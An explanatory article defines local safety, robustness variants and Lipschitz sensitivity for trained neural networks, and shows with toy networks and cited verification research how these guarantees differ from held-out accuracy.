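# Local safety and sensitivity of trained neural networks: definitions, evidence, and how they differ from held-out accuracy

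## Background: trained networks, distances and held-out accuracy

A trained neural network is locally safe if every input close to a training example gets an output close to that example's label. Its sensitivity is how far apart its outputs can be for two inputs that are close together. Local safety and limits on sensitivity apply to every input in some region, so a single exception violates them. People who build networks usually measure held-out accuracy, which is the share of examples not used in training that the network classifies correctly. A network can have high held-out accuracy and still violate these requirements, or meet them and have low accuracy.

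### A trained network as a function

*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) describes a trained network as a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. For an image, the input list holds the values of its pixels. Each image in MNIST, a widely used collection of greyscale handwritten digits, has 28 rows of 28 pixels, so the input is 784 brightness values, commonly scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The output is ten numbers, one for each digit.

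The network consists of small units arranged in layers, each layer feeding the next. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant (the *bias*), and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Research on proving properties of networks usually uses the rectified linear unit, or *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, a unit with one input x, weight 2 and bias 1 computes max(0, 2x + 1), which is 3 when x = 1 and 0 when x = −1. A network with any number of these units computes a function made of straight or flat pieces joined at creases.

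Training sets the weights and biases using *training pairs* (x̂, y), where x̂ is an input and y is its *label*, the recorded answer for that input. A loss function measures how badly the outputs fit the labels, and the training procedure changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the pairs. The weights stay fixed after training, so f is then a fixed function.

A label can be a single number, such as a temperature. In classification it names a class, which is often convenient to write as a vector with a 1 in the position of the right class and 0 everywhere else. The network's outputs are *scores* (many papers call them logits), and the predicted class is the one with the highest score, as in the definition in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025).

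As an example, a toy network takes an image of two pixels, with brightness x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, and names the brighter one. Two ReLU units compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the scores for "left" and "right" are 3h₁ and 3h₂. The image (0.7, 0.3) gets scores (1.2, 0), so its class is "left". The *margin*, meaning the highest score minus the second highest, is 1.2. Many networks add a last step called softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 and keeps their order. Softmax turns (1.2, 0) into about (0.77, 0.23). If the label is written as (1, 0), each entry of the output is then about 0.23 away from the label. Without softmax the distances are 0.2 and 0, so a requirement on outputs has to specify whether softmax is applied.

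### Distances and the ε-ball

"Close" needs a definition too. A *norm* measures the length of a vector, and the distance between two inputs a and b is the norm of their difference. Two norms dominate the literature:

- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²).
- The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single entry, max |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same changes in opposite order. Turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white moves the image a distance of 1 under both norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1, some lighter and some darker, moves it only 0.1 under L∞ but 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 under L2. The second change is therefore a tenth the size of the first under L∞ but nearly three times its size under L2.

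The *ε-ball* around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. For a two-pixel image, the L2 ball is a disc and the L∞ ball is a square. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing requirements on networks, draws such a ball around a handwritten 7, and every image inside should still count as a 7. Even if each of the image's 784 pixels could take only two values inside the ball, it would hold 2⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10²³⁶, which is too many to check one at a time.

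Whether the toy network's class changes within a given radius can depend on the norm. The L∞ ball of radius 0.25 around (0.7, 0.3) contains the image (0.45, 0.55), which has scores (0, 0.3) and class "right". The L2 ball of the same radius contains no image of that class, because the nearest image with equal pixels, (0.5, 0.5), is about 0.28 away.

### The Lipschitz constant

A classical measure of a function's sensitivity is its *Lipschitz constant* L. For a function of one variable, the steepness of a straight line joining two points on the graph is the size of the change in output divided by the size of the change in input. L is the smallest number that no such steepness exceeds. For the unit max(0, 2x + 1), the line from x = −1 to x = 1 rises by 3 over a distance of 2, so its steepness is 1.5. Any two points to the right of −0.5 give a steepness of 2, and no pair gives more, so L = 2.

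For a network with many inputs and outputs, distances take the place of the simple differences:

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖ for all inputs a and b,

where ‖·‖ is the chosen norm. If L is 50 and two inputs lie 0.1 apart, their outputs differ by at most 5. The value of L depends on the norms. The toy network has a Lipschitz constant of about 4.2 when L2 measures both inputs and outputs, and of 6 when L∞ does.

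The constant is *global* if a and b range over all possible inputs and *local* if they range only over a stated region. The unit above always outputs 0 for inputs below −0.5, so its local constant on the interval from −3 to −1 is 0, although its global constant is 2. A low local constant is therefore no evidence about inputs outside its region. Some functions have local constants but no global one. For example, x² grows steeper without limit, but its steepness between 0 and 1 never exceeds 2.

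*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with controlled Lipschitz constants, notes that feed-forward networks built from standard layers all have a finite global constant unless they use attention, the mechanism at the core of today's language models. Ordinary training, however, leaves the value of that constant unknown. The tutorial also notes that the constant applies to the scores and not to the class, which changes abruptly. In the toy network, the images (0.501, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.501) have almost the same scores but different classes. No bound on the scores can prevent such a jump at the border between two classes, but a bound can keep the border away from inputs with a large margin.

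### What held-out accuracy estimates

A network could classify all its training pairs correctly by memorising them, so its performance on those pairs is poor evidence of how it will perform on new inputs. The standard remedy is the holdout method. In *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, Raschka (2018) describes splitting the labelled examples at random, training on one part (often two thirds) and testing on the rest. Held-out accuracy is the share of the test examples that the network classifies correctly.

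Let D be the distribution from which nature, or a data-collection process, draws pairs (X, Y) of inputs and right answers. That share estimates the probability that f assigns class Y to X when the pair is a new random draw from D. This probability is an average over D, so common kinds of input affect it more than rare ones. The estimate is sound if the test examples are independent draws from D and nobody used them to choose the network.

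Its sampling error is easy to work out. With accuracy ACC on n test examples, Raschka gives the approximate 95% interval as

ACC ± 1.96 · √(ACC · (1 − ACC) / n).

For 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.0022, and the interval is 95% plus or minus about 0.4 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many images. The error is largest for a network that is right half the time, when 10,000 examples give an interval of about plus or minus one percentage point. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that many popular benchmarks have test sets of 10,000 examples. It also calculates that a bound that holds for any finite sample, without the normal approximation behind the formula, needs roughly 15,000 examples for the same precision.

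The approximation can mislead on small test sets. If a network gets all 100 examples right, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%. The exact method of Clopper and Pearson, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes for tests of language models, gives 96.4% to 100%.

Formulas for sampling error don't account for a change in the source of the data, and even a slight change can affect accuracy far more than sampling error does. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) evaluates 30 existing classifiers on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers drew about 2,000 new images from the same large repository as the original, matched the mix of search keywords, followed the original labelling instructions and removed near-duplicates. One network scored 95.0% on the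 original 10,000 test images (confidence interval 94.6% to 95.4%) but 88.5% on the new set (87.0% to 89.9%). The drop of 6.5 points is about fifteen times the margin of error of the original score.

One possible explanation for the drop was that researchers had compared their designs on the same CIFAR-10 test images for years, which breaks the condition that nobody used them in choosing the network. Recht and colleagues thought this unlikely, since the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed and those with the best original scores lost the least. They attributed the drop to small natural differences between the two sets of images. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), found drops of 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and of 11 to 14% on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. So the plus or minus 0.4 points applies to one source of images, and a new collection that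 people would describe in the same words may be a different source.

### Right on average and true throughout a region

Even with a perfect test set and no change of source, held-out accuracy would leave a different kind of question open. It concerns a random draw:

The class of f(X) is Y with probability p, for (X, Y) drawn from D.

A requirement on a region has another logical form:

For every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, the output f(x) meets a stated condition.

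The toy network shows how far apart these can be. Pick images at random from the L∞ ball of radius 0.25 around (0.7, 0.3), and 98% of them get the class "left". The other 2% fill one small corner of the square. As an average 98% looks good, but the claim that every image in the ball gets the class "left" is false. (In that corner the right pixel really is brighter, so the network's answer is correct and the requirement is at fault: ε was too large for the label to hold across the whole ball.)

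In a ball with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, the exceptions can take up so little of the volume that random draws almost never hit them, while a deliberate search finds them quickly. An *adversarial example* is an ordinary input that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but that the network gets wrong. Brau and colleagues describe such inputs as worst-case noise that is easy to compute for many trained networks but rarely occurs by chance.

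The two forms also require different evidence. A sample is enough to estimate an average, and one more error among 10,000 test images lowers the estimate by 0.01 percentage points. A single *counterexample*, an input that violates the condition, disproves a claim about a whole region, but no number of passed tests proves it. Proof requires an argument that covers all the inputs in the region together.

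In practice, people often combine local checks with an average over inputs. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a designer would ideally know how the network behaves in the ball around every possible input, but that methods for proving this do not scale to the network sizes that single-ball methods can handle. The common substitute is to check the balls around a chosen set of inputs. Each check covers every point in its ball, but the share of balls that pass is an average, so it has sampling error and depends on where the inputs came from.

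A guarantee over a region can be just as uninformative about accuracy. A network that returns the same scores for every input has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the lowest possible, and on ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time. Local safety rules this network out because it requires outputs near the labels, and one fixed output cannot be within δ of two labels that are more than 2δ apart. But local safety constrains f only in the balls around training inputs, so a locally safe network may give any output for a held-out image outside those balls.

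## Local safety and sensitivity written as formulas

Automated proof about neural networks began with a requirement simpler than local safety, namely that the output stay inside a fixed range. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, called a network safe if

l ≤ f(x) ≤ h for every input x in the domain,

where the user chooses the thresholds l and h. The definition suits quantities with hard limits, such as the reach of an industrial robot arm or the dose of a drug. Their test case was a network that takes the angles of a robot arm's six joints and predicts one coordinate of the arm's tip. All 141 training examples came from a region that they considered safe for the arm, so every label lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. For some inputs the trained network still gave predictions outside that range, although its typical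 error on unseen examples was only about 0.024 metres.

Requiring only that the output stay within a range is weak. A network that predicts 0 metres for every joint position meets this requirement, and so does one that predicts 0.3 where the right answer is −0.3. Excluding such networks takes a requirement that compares the output with the right answer for particular inputs.

In a follow-up, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) compared the solvers available for such proofs. By the account of Leofante and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, the follow-up also covered "local invariance and global sensitivity". An invariance condition, in their survey, combines a precondition on the input with a postcondition on the output:

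For every x, if pre(x) holds, then post(f(x)) holds.

The 2010 condition is global because its precondition allows every input in the domain. A local version covers only a specified region. For local safety, the precondition is "x lies within ε of x̂" and the postcondition is "f(x) lies within δ of y". A sensitivity bound compares two outputs, so its formula needs two inputs. To check such a bound for all pairs of inputs, a solver has to handle two copies of the network at once. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on a solver for ReLU networks, gives this as one reason the global version is difficult to check.

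*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces most work in the field to two goals listed by Kurd and Kelly, who were among the first to set out what to verify in networks for safety-critical uses. The goals are that outputs should not be hazardous and that the network should withstand disturbances to its inputs. An output range serves the first goal and a sensitivity bound serves the second. Local safety serves both because it specifies which outputs are acceptable and requires them to stay acceptable when the input shifts a little.

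### Five conditions on one ball

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four definitions of robustness and discuss the condition behind local safety as a variant. Given a training pair (x̂, y), each condition below has to hold for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε:

- **Local safety (ε, δ):** ‖f(x) − y‖ ≤ δ.
- **Standard robustness (ε, δ):** ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.
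- **Lipschitz robustness (ε, L):** ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x̂‖.
- **Classification robustness (ε):** the highest score in f(x) is the one for class y.
- **Strong classification robustness (ε, τ):** the score for class y in f(x) is at least τ, where the scores are softmax probabilities.

A network is locally safe if the first condition holds at every training pair. The other four apply to one pair at a time. The first three work for any kind of output, including the position of a robot arm, while the last two apply only to classification.

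*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) equates standard robustness with continuity at x̂ for a fixed ε and δ. Textbook continuity requires that a suitable positive ε exists for every positive δ. ReLU networks are continuous, so for any positive δ, each of them has standard robustness at every input if ε is small enough. Similarly, if a network fits every training label with an error below δ, it is locally safe for some positive ε, because there are only finitely many training pairs. Calling a network locally safe therefore conveys little unless ε is specified.

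Lipschitz robustness replaces the fixed allowance δ with one that shrinks towards zero as x approaches x̂. With L = 2, an input 0.1 away may change the output by at most 0.2, and an input 0.001 away by at most 0.002. Casadio and colleagues regard this definition as the most desirable of their four but also the hardest to interpret. They ask what it would mean for two sets of class probabilities to differ by no more than twice the distance between two images. L is easier to interpret for physical quantities. For the robot arm, it is in metres per radian, and an engineer could work out a reasonable value from the length of the arm.

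The condition compares each x only with the centre of the ball, so it is weaker than a bound on the local Lipschitz constant, which covers every pair of inputs in the ball. Suppose that L = 1 and f(x̂) = 0. At a distance of about 0.1 from x̂, the output can lie anywhere between roughly −0.1 and 0.1, so it could change from one end of that range to the other over a width of 0.001, giving a slope of about 200. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) uses the same comparison with the centre, within a radius r of each training example.

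Strong classification robustness puts a threshold on the probability of the true class so that networks can be trained for it. Training adjusts weights by following the slope of a loss function, and the probability changes smoothly, so training can push it above the threshold. Which class scores highest has no useful slope, because it stays the same under most small changes and then jumps. Casadio and colleagues report that DL2, a system for training networks under logical constraints, sets the threshold at 0.52.

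### Three small networks

A task with a single input shows how the conditions differ from each other and from accuracy. The input x ranges from 0 to 1, and the correct class is 0 if x < 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The training pairs are (0.2, 0) and (0.8, 1), and the held-out inputs are spread evenly over the interval. Each network has one output and predicts class 1 if that output is at least 0.5, and class 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the balls around the two training inputs are the intervals from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 0.9.

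**Network A** is ReLU(5x − 2) − ReLU(5x − 3). Its output is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.6, and stays there. It passes 0.5 at x = 0.5, so every prediction is right.

**Network B** has the output 0.4 for every input. Its prediction is always class 0, which is right for half the interval.

**Network C** is A plus a narrow triangular spike centred on x = 0.25, with height 1 and a base of 0.002. Three more ReLU units are enough to build the spike:

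1000 · [ReLU(x − 0.249) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.25) + ReLU(x − 0.251)].

C gives the wrong class only where the spike is at least 0.5 high, a stretch 0.001 wide. Its accuracy is therefore 99.9%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over the interval | 100% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Smallest δ for local safety, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Smallest δ for standard robustness at both training inputs, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
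| Largest output difference for any two inputs within 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Lipschitz constant | 5 | 0 | 1,000 |

A is locally safe with δ = 0, even though its slope between the classes is 5, because all of that slope lies outside the two balls. B, like any constant network, has the best possible sensitivity, but it is not locally safe for any δ below 0.6, because its output at x = 0.8 is 0.6 away from the label.

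Network C fits both training labels exactly and is wrong on only one input in a thousand. But at x = 0.25 it outputs 1 where the nearby label is 0, so it is not locally safe for any δ below 1. A test on 1,000 held-out inputs would find no errors about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). Narrowing the spike brings the accuracy as close to 100% as one likes without making the violation any smaller. Moving the spike to x = 0.35, outside both balls, makes the network locally safe with δ = 0 and leaves the accuracy at 99.9%. The two balls cover only 40% of the interval, so a network could be locally safe with δ = 0 and still be wrong almost everywhere outside them.

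Networks trained on real data rarely meet a condition at every training pair, so Casadio and colleagues grade them with three percentages. *Constraint satisfaction* is the share of inputs for which the condition holds throughout the ball. *Constraint security* is the share for which a given attack, a deliberate search for violations, finds none. *Constraint accuracy* is the share of random draws from the balls that meet the condition. Under classification robustness, C has a constraint satisfaction of 50%, because the ball around 0.2 fails and the one around 0.8 passes. Its constraint accuracy is 99.75%, because C is wrong on half a percent of the ball around 0.2. Its constraint security is 100% against an attack that starts at the training input and follows the slope, because the output is flat there and the attack has no slope to follow.

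### The label or the network's own output

Standard robustness and local safety differ in only one term. Standard robustness requires f(x) to stay near f(x̂), while local safety requires it to stay near y. At the pair (0.8, 1), network B scores perfectly on standard robustness and poorly on local safety. The same is true of an image classifier that reads a stop sign, and every slightly altered copy of it, as a speed limit sign.

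Papers on proofs often use the version with the network's own output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), for example, defines the robustness problem as deciding whether the network assigns every input in a small neighbourhood of x* the same class that it assigns to x*.

Casadio and colleagues argue for this version when the condition is part of training. Their loss function has the form

α · (ordinary loss) + β · (penalty for violating the condition),

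in which α and β set the balance between fitting the labels and being robust. If the penalty uses the label y, it also falls on a network that is stable around x̂ but wrong there. The penalty then does part of the ordinary loss's work, and the two weights no longer have their intended meaning. They also note that strong classification robustness cannot switch to the network's own output, because finding the network's top class takes the very step that the definition was meant to avoid. They count this as one more reason to prefer the other definitions.

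This is a good argument about how to design a loss function. It is weaker for a finished system, where a stable answer can still be wrong and someone eventually has to check the labels. However, a comparison with f(x̂) needs no label, so it also works for inputs the network receives in use, whereas local safety is meaningful only around labelled inputs.

Wurm makes a similar distinction between a network that keeps a *given* class j throughout the ball and one that keeps *some* class throughout. A checker for the first question can answer the second by trying each class in turn. Wurm proves that the first question can also be efficiently translated into the second if the network may use ReLU units and distance is measured by a p-norm (the family that includes L2 and L∞). For some other units, even determining which of two scores is larger can be impossible in the standard model of computation.

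### What follows from what

Suppose that the network's error at the training input is at most η, so ‖f(x̂) − y‖ ≤ η, and that it has standard robustness (ε, δ) there. A detour from f(x) to y by way of f(x̂) is at least as long as the direct route, so for every x in the ball

‖f(x) − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ + ‖f(x̂) − y‖ ≤ δ + η.

If this is true at every training pair, the network is locally safe with η + δ. For a robot arm, a training error of 0.01 metres and a standard robustness of 0.02 metres keep every prediction in the ball within 0.03 metres of the recorded position. In the table above, B has η = 0.6 at its worse training input and δ = 0, while C has η = 0 and δ = 1. The sums match their local safety values. An engineer can therefore measure fit and stability separately and add them.

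Going the other way, take any two inputs a and b in the same ball of a locally safe network. Both outputs lie within δ of the same label, so

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ ‖f(a) − y‖ + ‖y − f(b)‖ ≤ 2δ.

With b = x̂, this is standard robustness with 2δ. The factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. If the recorded position is 0.20 metres, predictions of 0.17 and 0.23 are both within 0.03 of it but 0.06 apart. For softmax probabilities measured with the L∞ norm, the factor disappears because the label's entries are 0 and 1, and an output can't go below 0 or above 1. Local safety limits sensitivity only for pairs of inputs that share a ball. It doesn't limit how much the output changes between the balls, where all of the increase in network A's output occurs.

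Lipschitz robustness (ε, L) implies standard robustness (ε, εL), since no input in the ball is further than ε from x̂. The converse fails, as Casadio and colleagues show. Standard robustness allows the output to change by δ over any distance, however short, so the change can be steep enough to violate any given L. Their statement that some robust models fail for every L applies to functions with jumps. A ReLU network always has a finite Lipschitz constant, but L can't be calculated from ε and δ alone. For example, if a network's output rises by 0.01 within 0.0001 of x̂ and then stays level, the network has standard robustness with δ = 0.01 at ε = 0.1. Dividing δ by ε gives 0.1, but L must be at least 100.

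The constants chosen for a comparison can matter as much as the form of the definitions. Casadio and colleagues used ε = 0.1, L = 10 and δ = 10, with scores between −100 and 100. With these values, Lipschitz robustness limits score changes to at most 1 within ε of an input, while their standard robustness condition allows changes of up to 10. When training for one works better than training for the other, some of the gap may come from this tenfold difference in strictness.

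Strong classification robustness is a form of local safety. With softmax outputs, one-hot labels and the L∞ norm, an output is within δ of the label exactly when the true class has a probability of at least 1 − δ. The other probabilities then add up to at most δ, so each is within δ of 0. The DL2 threshold of 0.52 therefore corresponds to δ = 0.48.

A threshold above 0.5 also guarantees the right class, because every other class must then have a probability below 0.5. Casadio and colleagues warn that a threshold of 0.5 or below does not guarantee this. For example, if the true class has a probability of 0.40 and two others have 0.45 and 0.15, the true class meets a threshold of 0.4 but the network predicts the wrong class. Classification robustness does not imply the strong version either, since among ten classes a true class with a probability of 0.3 can still have the highest probability.

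None of this holds for raw scores. If the label is (1, 0) and the scores are (12, 3), the predicted class is correct by a margin of 9, but the output is 11 away from the label, so a confident correct answer would fail local safety.

### Scores near 50%

Standard robustness and classification robustness agree when the network scores the right class well above the others. If no score can change by more than δ, the top score can fall by at most δ and the runner-up can rise by at most δ, so the class cannot change while the margin between them at x̂ is above 2δ. At smaller margins, one condition can hold while the other fails.

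Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical MNIST images, to which the network gives an 85% and a 51% probability of being a 7. The table below applies three of the conditions to their cases. It assumes that 7 is the right label, that all the remaining probability goes to 9, and that each change is the largest that any image in the ball produces.

| Probability of 7 | Standard robustness, δ = 0.1 | Classification robustness | Local safety, δ = 0.2 |
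|---|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | holds | holds | holds |
| 85% → 45% | fails | fails | fails |
| 51% → 49% | holds | fails | fails |
| 51% → 91% | fails | holds | fails |

The fall from 51% to 49% hardly changes the output but changes the class. The rise from 51% to 91% doesn't change the class, although a slight change to the image has made the network far more confident. Casadio and colleagues consider classification robustness wrong in both cases, because it rules out the harmless change and allows the serious one. Both cases violate local safety with δ = 0.2 even before the image is altered, since an output of 51% is already 0.49 away from the label.

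How far to accept their judgement depends on how the output is used. If a sorting machine uses only the class, the flip sends the item to the wrong place and the jump in confidence does no harm. If a clinic sends every case below 90% to a doctor, the jump from 51% to 91% means that no doctor sees a case the network was nearly undecided about. The slip from 51% to 49% has no effect there, because a doctor sees the case either way.

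Neither condition implies the other, but Wurm proves that for ReLU networks and the L∞ distance, the problem of checking either one can be quickly translated into the problem of checking the other. A checker for one can therefore serve for both. A sum from a related proof by Wurm shows part of the idea. Extra units add up the amounts by which other classes' scores exceed the score of class j. The total is 0 exactly where class j has the highest score, ties included, so checking whether class j keeps the highest score amounts to checking whether the total stays at 0.

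### Training inputs that lie close together

Casadio and colleagues point out that both kinds of classification robustness assume that training inputs lie away from the borders between classes. If the ball around an ambiguous image overlaps the ball around a similar image with a different label, an input in the overlap would have to belong to both classes, so no network can satisfy the requirement. Standard robustness can always be satisfied, for example by a constant network.

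If the balls around two training inputs overlap, local safety requires the output for any input in both balls to lie within δ of both labels. With labels 0 and 1, δ must then be at least 0.5, which is too large to separate the classes. In the single-input task, the training inputs are 0.6 apart, so the balls touch when ε reaches 0.3.

Even balls that stay apart force the network to be steep between them. Let D be the distance between two training inputs whose labels are 1 apart. On the straight line between the inputs, the edges of the two balls are D − 2ε apart, and the outputs there differ by at least 1 − 2δ. Any locally safe network therefore has

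L ≥ (1 − 2δ) / (D − 2ε).

For the pairs (0.2, 0) and (0.8, 1), with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the bound is 1/0.4 = 2.5. Network A's slope of 5 is twice this minimum. Making local safety stricter, with a larger ε or a smaller δ, raises the minimum slope and therefore the lowest possible global Lipschitz constant.

Lassance and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier whose output jumps from one label to the other halfway between two training inputs of different classes. Its output is constant around each input, up to half the distance to the other, but it has no global Lipschitz constant. This case corresponds to D − 2ε = 0 in the formula. A ReLU network cannot jump, but its output can change as steeply as its weights allow.

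They also measured the L∞ distance between differently labelled images in several standard collections. A function that fits all the labels exactly needs a Lipschitz constant above about 4. Very few pairs of images from different classes are closer than 0.3, so balls with a radius of 0.15 would hardly ever overlap. A strict local safety requirement at that radius, which is larger than the 0.1 Casadio and colleagues used for their networks, is therefore at least consistent for almost all pairs.

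## Extending the requirement from training points to all inputs

Local safety constrains a network only inside the ε-balls around its training inputs, and these balls fill almost none of the input space. For MNIST the space is a cube with 784 dimensions, one per pixel, and each side runs from 0 to 1. An L∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a smaller cube with sides of length 0.2, so its share of the volume is at most

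0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸.

The true share is usually smaller still. A black pixel can only get lighter, so each one halves the part of the ball that lies inside the cube, and most pixels in an MNIST image are black. Even if none of the balls around MNIST's 60,000 training images overlapped, together they would fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴³ of the cube. At a radius of 0.4, one ball still fills at most 10⁻⁷⁶ of the cube.

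In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) object to local requirements because a network in use will very likely receive inputs that are not close to any known input.

### Volume and realistic inputs

The balls could fill a tiny share of the cube's volume and still contain most of the inputs that a network will receive. Nearly all images in the cube are noise, and realistic digits fill a negligible part of its volume. The figure of 10⁻⁵⁴³ is therefore compatible with balls that contain almost every realistic digit or hardly any. Similarly, if all realistic inputs lay on a thin curve across a square, small discs along the curve could cover them all and leave most of the square empty. Finding out what share of realistic digits the balls contain requires measuring distances between real images.

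*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) finds that verified balls around reference inputs are too small to cover test inputs, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) also calls them too restrictive for unseen data. Both papers propose other kinds of region. The 2022 paper defines regions by activation patterns, meaning which of the network's units are on or off, and these regions covered 84% of the MNIST data. The drawback is that the network then determines which inputs count as similar, whereas anyone can check the distance between two images.

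### Why a classifier cannot keep its class everywhere

The obvious way to extend classification robustness to all inputs is to require that

if ‖a − b‖ ≤ ε, then f(a) and f(b) have the same class, for all inputs a and b.

Only a network that gives every input the same class can meet this requirement. If we fade an image of a 3 into an image of an 8 in ten equal steps, no pixel changes by more than 0.1 in any step. With ε = 0.1, each image must have the same class as the one before it, so the 3 and the 8 must have the same class. The same argument works for a smaller ε, with more steps.

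Allowing a different radius at each input doesn't help either. If a and b have different classes, then somewhere on the straight line from a to b there is a point where the class first stops being that of a. Every ball around this point contains inputs with a's class and inputs with another class. Varying the radius also fails in any other connected space (roughly, a space that is all in one piece) with more than one class. If every input had a ball of its own class, the inputs of one class would form an open set and so would all the others, but a connected space cannot be split into two non-empty open sets.

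The argument fails if the input space has separate pieces. In a loan application, for example, the purpose of the loan is a category, and nothing lies between "car" and "education". *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier fairness checkers that divided the inputs by category for this reason. Such a checker still reports a violation when a small change in a continuous quantity, such as income, changes the class.

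Bounds on scores have no such problem, because scores can change gradually. A sensitivity bound requires

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ δ whenever ‖a − b‖ ≤ ε, for all inputs a and b in the domain.

Network A, from the single-input task, meets this requirement with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5 and still separates the two classes perfectly. However, δ cannot be arbitrarily small. The training inputs 0.2 and 0.8 are six steps of 0.1 apart, and the output has to rise from 0 to 1 between them, so at least one step must change the output by 1/6 or more.

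Researchers use "global robustness" both for this bound on scores and for various conditions on classes. None of these definitions depends on the correct labels, so swapping the names of two output classes for every input would preserve every guarantee but lower accuracy.

### An extra output for inputs near a border

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an output ⊥, meaning "not robust here". Their definition requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same class unless at least one gets ⊥. Bands of ⊥ at least ε wide therefore separate the classes.

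Their construction uses Lipschitz constants. Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i, and let j be the class with the highest score. Within a distance r, score j can fall by at most Kⱼr and score i can rise by at most Kᵢr. The network therefore calculates

s⊥ = the largest value of sᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · r over all classes i other than j,

and outputs ⊥ if s⊥ exceeds sⱼ. Any other answer comes with a guarantee that the class stays the same within r. Setting r = ε/2 gives global robustness for ε. If two inputs within ε of each other both get a real class, the point halfway between them lies within ε/2 of each, so it must have both classes, which means that they are the same.

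The two-pixel network that identifies the brighter pixel gives the image (0.7, 0.3) scores of 1.2 and 0. Under L∞, each score has a Lipschitz constant of 6, so s⊥ is 12r and the guarantee extends to r = 0.1. But the nearest image with equal pixels is 0.2 away. The formula guarantees only half that distance because it adds the worst-case changes in the two scores. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds the difference between the scores. Here the difference is 3(x₁ − x₂), which has a Lipschitz constant of 6, so the guarantee extends to 0.2.

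The drawback is that some inputs get no answer. For the two-pixel network with ε = 0.1, even the tighter version outputs ⊥ for every image whose pixels differ by less than 0.1, which is 19% of all possible images. A network that outputs ⊥ for everything trivially satisfies the definition, so the guarantee means little unless we also know what share of realistic inputs the network classifies correctly.

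It also depends on Kᵢ being a true upper bound. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier implementations could certify answers that were not robust, and that an attacker could exploit this. Some relied on power iteration, an approximation method that does not guarantee an upper bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs about the code.

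### A requirement only on confident inputs

Athavale and colleagues restrict the requirement to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence, without changing the network's outputs. If the network's confidence at a, meaning its highest softmax probability, is above a threshold κ, the network must assign every input within ε of a the same class as a. The class may still change at a border between classes, provided that the confidence is at most κ everywhere within ε of the border.

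A sensitivity bound on the raw scores already implies a guarantee of this kind, because it prevents the predicted class from changing wherever the margin is above 2δ. With δ = 1, a softmax probability above e²/(1 + e²), about 88%, ensures this margin.

The researchers trained small networks on four collections of personal records. For the network that predicts credit risk, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large input distances. The proof holds even though the network is only 71% accurate.

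With two classes, every input except an exact tie has a confidence above 0.5, so κ = 0.5 brings back the impossible requirement. If κ is too high, the requirement may not apply to any input. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searches for the lowest threshold at which networks built from logic gates are globally robust. On census data, when up to four or five bits could flip in the binary code of each numerical feature, no valid input reached the threshold it found. Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all scores by 100 leaves the predicted classes and accuracy unchanged, but it can push every input below the threshold, and the requirement then holds only because it applies to no inputs.

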